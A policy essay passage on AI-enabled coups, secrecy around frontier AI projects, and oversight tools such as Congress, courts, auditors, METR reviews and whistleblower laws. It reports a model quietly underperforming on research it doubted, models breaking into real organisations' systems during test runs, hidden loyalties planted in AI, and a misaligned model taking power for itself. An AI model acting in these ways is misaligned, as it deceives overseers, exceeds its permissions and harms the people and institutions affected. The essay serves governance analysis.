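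Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think that AI could remove this check. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at such things as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and they argue as follows:

1. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse.
2. AI systems could do more and more of this work, and their designers could make them obey one person.
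3. Designers might also give a system a hidden loyalty that its users and auditors cannot detect.
4. A few people with sole access to the strongest models would have better advice, and better tools for hacking and persuasion, than anyone who might resist them.
5. A small group could therefore do what used to take thousands of willing people.

They expect weaker scrutiny in a crisis, when a head of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI systems before anyone has checked whose orders the systems follow.

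A little arithmetic shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose an abuse needs *n* people, and each of them has the same chance *p* of refusing or telling a journalist, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of not going along, an invented figure, the chance that everyone goes along is under 2 per cent for 200 people, 67 per cent for 20 and 90 per cent for five. Real people are less independent, since agencies choose staff who can keep secrets and colleagues influence one another. The calculation therefore exaggerates the protection a large staff gives, but a small staff still gives less.

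*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds that outsiders would have little to notice. It studies "internal deployment", in which only the organisation that built a model uses it. In ordinary corporate wrongdoing, managers have to give instructions to other people and leave a trail of documents, but an executive with sole access to a very capable model might be able to avoid both.

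Fast progress might not be visible from outside either. Stix and colleagues assume that better training methods currently let a developer reach the same performance with a third of the computing power each year. If AI researchers raised that yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, a year's progress would take six months. Better software needs no new buildings or power stations, the signs that outsiders usually look for. The study is about companies, but Stix and colleagues note that many of the same concerns would remain if companies merged with a government project.

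This argument weakens the fourth premise of the case for wider secrecy, that the risk of abuse does not rise as fast as the threat. With AI, the same improvements increase both the threat and the opportunity for abuse. A model that lets one criminal do the work of a team of hackers also lets one official do the work of a department. The risk of abuse could therefore rise even if, as Posner and Vermeule suppose, officials are as honest in an emergency as at any other time.

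No head of state can yet replace an army with machines, so using AI to seize a whole country remains a forecast. Smaller abuses require much less capable systems. A government that wanted to read its critics' messages, map their friendships and look for something to charge them with once needed a large staff, but current models can do much of that reading and sorting.

The person giving the orders is also at risk. In a LessWrong discussion of the study *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust it, and can't easily use people to keep it under control. If the model were misaligned, it could take the power for itself, and a very small group would be the least likely to notice.

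### Companies, leaks and shared control

Supporters of a government project can correctly answer that secret control by a company has the same fault. Forethought thinks hidden loyalties are most likely to come from the leaders of AI projects, who may not be government officials. Townhall reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the leading developers agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. That promise covers companies, so a government project would need its own.

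The two cases still differ in who can step in. If a company hid a dangerous system, police could search its offices and a court could order it to stop. A government hiding one commands the police, can classify the evidence and can prosecute whoever reveals it. While there are several leading companies, each also has the skill to examine the others' models, but a single project would leave nobody outside it with comparable skill.

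Refusals and leaks have not been a reliable check on secret state programmes, but they can still deter abuse, because an official planning it can't know whether somebody will talk. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies secretly gave military intelligence, and later the NSA, copies of millions of international telegrams. This programme, called SHAMROCK, lasted thirty years even though it depended on people in several organisations. Towards the end, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month, and when Congress investigated, it could question people who had taken part. A model could read far more telegrams than the analysts did, and investigators would have fewer witnesses.

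AI systems might themselves refuse to help someone seize power. Forethought recommends training them to obey the law and to turn down such requests. OpenAI found that a model quietly did worse work on research it had ethical doubts about, which suggests that models won't always do as they are told. But whoever controls a model's training can try to remove refusals they dislike. American policy has also become less favorable to refusals of this kind. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic and the June memorandum, a supplier whose model refused to help with a coup might lose its military work unless a law or contract made an exception for such refusals.

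The best reply is that a government could set up a project in which several people share control. In Forethought's version, no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and the armed forces would buy from several suppliers. Congressional committees, the courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the central project, and both parties would have the same tools for political strategy as the president. Forethought would still prefer to avoid a single project unless it was needed to reduce other risks.

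The protection a two-person rule gives depends on where in the hierarchy it applies. Two American officers have to act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch. The rule guards against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. Similarly, requiring two engineers to approve every change to a model would not guard against a rogue leader who gives them orders.

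Secrecy can also defeat shared control. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the agreement in 1946, when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act and cut Britain off from American nuclear research. The senator behind the Act later told Churchill that he would not have proposed it if he had seen the agreement.

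### Allies

Britain responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Few countries could do the same with frontier AI. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the strongest models. They also estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold every year.

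They draw their main lesson from the June order against Anthropic. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost two models without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. They conclude that access is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from an ally. Those customers knew what they had lost, but if the United States kept its best model hidden, an ally wouldn't know which defensive tools it lacked or that it ought to ask for them. British testers already can't be sure that the unpublished framework will let them examine new American models.

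Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own machines, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open models in reserve. Open models are a weaker substitute. In a British and American test in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5. An American ally would also find it awkward to rely on a Chinese company for its defence. The danger is still mostly in the future, because ordinary security failings account for most successful break-ins, and a hospital can install its patches without a frontier model.

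### Rivals

A rival government can't tell whether a hidden project is holding back. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and so tell power station fuel from bomb material, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the same chips in a data centre can do both permitted and forbidden work. If the United States paused its project for safety and said nothing, China would have no reason to slow down. She therefore recommends that the United States tell China about any such pause, ideally with evidence of the danger that caused it.

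Evidence of this kind would take years to prepare. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team, under lighter secrecy rules, develop ways to check what computers are being used for, perhaps with controls built into the chips. Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists tried out ways to measure each other's nuclear tests, to verify a treaty that limited the size of those tests.

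The argument for hiding capabilities from rivals is that uncertainty deters them. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and its neighbours have to assume that it does. A government that published exactly what its strongest model could do would help its enemies plan around that model, and might provoke them to build one like it.

Ambiguity can also make a country look more dangerous than it is. Iraq destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in the early 1990s, but Saddam Hussein left some doubt about this, partly to deter Iran. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. A rival might likewise act against a hidden American project if it believed the project was about to gain a decisive advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse expects spying and cyberattacks before open threats, and wants plans ready even for a threat of nuclear strikes.

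Deterrence therefore gives a government a reason to be vague about how strong its model is, but no reason to hide that the project exists, who commands it or what it has promised not to do. A secret project can't deter a rival that has never heard of it, and if the rival's spies discover it, the rival will have no published limits to weigh against its worst guess.

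## How secret AI work can be overseen

Some AI secrets are worth keeping, such as the method behind the December encryption weaknesses, but someone still has to check what officials and companies do with them. That overseer has to be independent of whoever keeps the secret, and must be able to see the evidence, understand it and act on it. A restaurant health inspector, for example, doesn't work for the owner, and can look in the fridge, recognize spoiled food and close the place.

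### Congress

After the Church Committee exposed decades of abuse, each house of Congress set up a permanent intelligence committee, and the law now requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". The committees' members don't owe their jobs to the president, and they can issue subpoenas, write laws or refuse funding. In 2003 Congress cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases of personal records for signs of terrorism, although journalists later reported that parts of it continued under secret budgets.

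How much members of Congress see depends on the executive. For a covert action, a secret operation abroad that the United States does not intend to admit, the president may in extraordinary circumstances inform only eight people: the two party leaders in each house and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The Bush administration limited briefings on its warrantless wiretapping to similarly small groups. After one of them, in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. He could do little more than keep a sealed copy of the letter.

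A briefing on a secret AI model would be at least as hard to follow. Since 2010, a president who limits who is briefed has had to review that limit after 180 days, then either let all members of both committees see the secret or explain in writing why not. At the 2026 pace, a leading AI company could release three new models in that time.

Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified benchmark, does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. This is better than secretly briefing only eight leaders, because committees have staff who can ask an engineer what a report means. Guariglia (2026),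 in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, adds that broad protection for companies' commercial information also keeps facts from Congress. Promising to keep a test result from competitors does not justify withholding it from a committee.

### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates its waste and lawbreaking, and reports to the agency's head and Congress. Inspectors general usually have staff with security clearances and access to the agency's files. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had misused national security letters, which let it demand phone and bank records without a judge's approval. He published the finding, and the FBI tightened its procedures.

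Inspectors general can't order an agency to change, and a president can fire them. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, received a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. He judged it credible and urgent, and told Congress it existed when the acting intelligence director withheld it. The House impeached Trump over the matter, and Trump fired Atkinson the following April. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them.

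The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, is harder to intimidate because its head serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can remove him. Intelligence agencies, above all the CIA, have long resisted its audits, and Hickok notes that Executive Order 14409 gives the GAO no role. The GAO could do useful work without seeing anything dangerous. For example, to check whether the NSA applies its threshold equally to every company, an auditor needs the list of models, their scores and the NSA director's decisions, but not the test questions.

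### Judges

Federal judges hold office for life, which makes them independent, and they can order an agency to release a document. They can also read secret documents in private. But usually the only people available to explain a secret document are the government's lawyers, who want it to stay secret. In the 1980s a judge in Washington faced about 14,000 pages on the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. He appointed a special master, an outside lawyer with a clearance, to go through a sample for him, and the appeals court allowed it.

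A judge who had to decide whether a description of an AI test would help hackers might need advice from an engineer with a security clearance. A judge in the suit over the White House's review framework doesn't need such advice, since the framework is seven pages long.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to approve wiretaps of suspected spies, works almost entirely on secret matters. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven judges from among the federal judges. For most of its history, the court heard only from the government. That is tolerable when the question is whether one person is a spy, but it was a poor way to decide whether the government could collect phone records in bulk.

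### The phone-records programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government moved the programme under the surveillance court, which ordered phone companies to hand over daily the numbers, time and length of their customers' calls, but not their content. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered.

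Analysts could start a search only from a phone number they had reason to link to terrorism. But they could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If everyone has 75 contacts, the third step reaches 75 × 75 × 75 people, more than 420,000.

The court renewed its approval about every 90 days, more than 30 times, but until August 2013 no judge wrote an opinion explaining why the law allowed the programme. It did act on violations once it heard of them. The court learned only from the government's admission in January 2009 that for almost three years the NSA had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively", and for about six months the NSA generally needed the court's permission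 for each number it searched.

Congress also knew of the programme, though some members knew more than others. The intelligence committees had received briefings, but in 2011 the House committee did not pass on a Justice Department paper about the programme to other members, many of whom then voted to renew section 215 without having read the paper. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so.

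On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The President and a group of senators then turned to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency whose members could read the classified files. In January 2014 the board found, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme:

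- The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them.
- If the whole country's phone records counted as "relevant", the word set no limit.
- The law covered records that already existed, but the companies had to hand over new ones every day.
- The law let the FBI collect records, not the NSA.

The board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably identified one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the FBI might have found him anyway. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. Defenders of the programme compared it to an insurance policy, which can be worth having even in years without a claim.

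President Obama cut the searches to two steps. In May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the law did not allow the programme. Section 215 expired at the end of that month, and a day later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The act also created a panel of outside lawyers to argue against the government in the surveillance court's important cases. It required the government to publish the court's significant opinions as far as possible.

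The board took about seven months to reach conclusions that the court and the committees had not reached in seven years. Its advantage over the judges was that it heard from both sides, asked for evidence that the programme had worked, and could publish its answer. The leak also did harm, since Snowden took many documents about foreign intelligence that had nothing to do with Americans' phone records. Such a board can easily be disabled. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without enough members to act.

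### Cleared outside experts

Judges and legislators often lack technical knowledge, but the government can bring in outsiders who have it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each device's key. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, SKIPJACK, and kept it secret. To reassure the public, the administration let five outside cryptographers examine the cipher, and they reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut.

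The reviewers were roughly right about SKIPJACK. After the NSA published the cipher in 1998, researchers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, which is uncomfortably close, but not on the full cipher. In 1994, however, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had discovered how users could defeat the spare-key system built around the cipher. The reviewers' interim report did not cover that system. A confidential review can miss problems outside its scope, and the people who keep the secret usually set that scope.

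METR's work has become the main test of this kind of review in AI. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch much of the harm. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, including examples that the public could not see.

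The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their finding is much less reassuring than "low risk" suggests, because the main reason for it weakens as models become more capable.

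Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own document, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. The reviewers publicly disclosed these terms and stated that Anthropic had done neither. METR had included a similar disclosure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access. Readers of such a disclosure at least learn whether something important is missing.

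In November Anthropic used its right to cut material from a METR report. The company had shared scores for unreleased models with METR and let METR interview staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

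Outside access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it thought privately. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that it had exceeded two. METR calculated one of the company's leading indicators at 1.97.

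Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason for hiding the methods, but a weaker one for giving the public only the more reassuring half of an uncertain estimate.

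In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, objects to any reliance on trusted reviewers at this stage. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so auditors have no standard to apply. An accountant can check a company's books in private because accounting rules are public and long established. If the evidence about AI risk stays private, researchers can't debate it and develop comparable rules.

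Others doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the inspectors regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors get their power from the law, and a bank can't dismiss them because it dislikes their findings.

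Access has improved in one respect. Under terms announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without permission, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may describe what kind of information was cut and say whether it thinks the cut was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice for another such role was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay and with which it already has a joint business. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who has other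 significant business with a laboratory should do this work.

A company checks its records more carefully when an outside reviewer will see them, even if the reviewer can't order it to do anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff found a set they had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

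### Protected whistleblowers

A whistleblower has usually seen the evidence and often understands it better than any outsider, but she lacks the power to act and protection from the people she accuses.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report certain problems to a regulator, Congress or their own managers. These problems are violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal a model, and a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. A worker punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and, if it didn't decide within 180 days, sue for her job and double her lost pay. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to waive these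 rights. The bill went to a Senate committee and has not become law. California's SB 53 protects some of the same people, mainly those who manage the gravest risks.

The bill's wording matters because many worried employees can't point to a specific danger. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the company. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the leading companies were not nearly careful enough and that the underlying fault was in their culture, more than in particular rules. A law can protect someone who reports a stolen model much more easily than someone who reports a bad culture, though the second person may know more about what could cause the next accident.

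An engineer on a classified project has fewer options. She can complain to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but she can go to prison for giving classified details to a journalist, even though the journalist may be free to publish them. If the official channels fail, she has no lawful alternative. They nearly failed in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence held back a whistleblower's complaint about Ukraine.

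### Partial openness

Officials can also keep less secret by publishing a limit and hiding only the capabilities behind it. In the 1990s, American rules generally let companies export encryption software freely only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Exporters could check their own products against the limit, while the NSA kept secret how it broke codes and how fast. Because the limit was public, outsiders could also show that it was wrong. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computers, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In 2000 the government dropped most of the limits.

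De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes the same approach for AI, with public thresholds and secret tests. Hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of a key, because there is nothing to count. Still, the government could announce that a model is covered if it can take over a simulated company network, unaided, in three out of ten attempts. The NSA would keep its test network secret so that nobody could train a model on it, but a developer could build its own practice networks to estimate roughly how its model would score. A hostile government would learn from the threshold that Washington worries about network attacks, but it can already learn this from the British institute's reports.

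De Mooy warns against relying on computing power alone, since a company can stay just under the threshold, and further training that uses little of it can add abilities after the computing power has been counted.

*Time limits.* Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, but it isn't clear when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they end. De Mooy proposes that the company be free to release the model at the deadline unless officials invoke a named legal power and give their reasons.

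The phone-records programme shows that a deadline helps when the people deciding on renewal are well informed. Section 215 expired unless Congress renewed it, and in 2011 Congress renewed it with many members poorly informed. In 2015, when the programme was public knowledge, the deadline forced a reform that the programme's defenders had been resisting. The surveillance court's 90-day limit achieved little because only the government appeared before the court to argue each renewal. Ackerman's proposal for rising majorities would have the same weakness if legislators voted without the facts.

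*Release after a fixed period.* Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has had to name the banks that borrow from its emergency window, but only after about two years. The delay lets a bank borrow without starting a panic, and the public can later check whether the Fed favoured anyone. Similarly, six months after a model's general release, officials could publish its test scores and the names of the partners they approved for early access. By then a newer model would probably have made the scores outdated. Details of unrepaired flaws would need to stay secret until the repair is out.

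*A public count of secret decisions.* De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, with prompt public notice whenever a review ends in a restriction. Counts can reveal a problem even when the details stay secret. After the 2015 reform, the intelligence agencies publicly reported that the NSA's collection of call records had more than tripled, from 151 million in 2016 to 534 million in 2017, while the number of targets fell from 42 to 40. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record collected under the new system since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some data it had no right to receive.

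A count is less informative when officials choose what to include, as they do with the yearly figure for software flaws. Readers might also guess which company a restriction concerned, but this seems a minor drawback when the restriction already affects customers.

### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. The company published the plan on 2 June, the day President Trump signed the executive order. Once CAISI had the staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also pay for a yearly independent audit, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically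 examine models that a company uses only internally. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

Under OpenAI's plan, developers themselves would have to publish the centre's findings and say how they responded, so officials could not suppress the results by ordering the centre to stop publishing, as the White House did in June. However, the centre's director would report to the commerce secretary or another member of the cabinet, which offers little protection from political pressure. An evaluator that can't block anything also has to rely on embarrassing companies into following its advice. OpenAI would be one of the companies evaluated, which gives it a reason to prefer this arrangement.

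The Center for American Progress wants the executive to have more power and more supervision. Under its proposal, Congress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, including an openly licensed one. Officials would have to disclose any restriction, a company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These checks would apply whatever law officials relied on, so they would cover a private letter like the one that switched off Fable 5. The override is the weakest part because, since *Chadha*, the president could veto it. A restriction that lapsed after a few weeks unless Congress voted to continue it would avoid that problem.

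The Center regards two bills introduced by the summer, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. Congress has passed neither. A third bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked order.

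Anthropic shared its own version of the Frontier Act with Congress, and it leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judges this version stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts it would be better than no law because it would displace so much state law. Critics also said it set an enormously high bar for the executive to block a model. Dario Amodei, who in June had publicly supported giving the government power to block releases, replied that the company could have better handled some of the issues its critics raised, including this one.

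Defenders of executive discretion object that a judge, a committee and a written statement of reasons all slow the government down, and that the people who write the statement may be the same few experts who should be studying the attack. The objection is strong against any rule that requires consent before officials act in the first hours, but most of these proposals don't require it. A power to restrict a model could follow the rule for urgent wiretaps, which now gives officials seven days to go to the court. The statement of reasons could be a page long at first. In June, officials spent hours pleading with Anthropic before the letter went out, so they presumably already knew their reasons.

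Delay also weakens oversight. METR's reviews in October and November covered the risk from models as they stood in July, and at the 2026 pace a leading company could release two more in the three months between. OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines raises a similar problem. It protects companies from a slow or hostile agency, but if the centre were short of money or staff, a dangerous model could reach the public because nobody had finished testing it. De Mooy's version handles this better because officials who needed longer could still hold a model back, as long as they named the law they were using and explained why.
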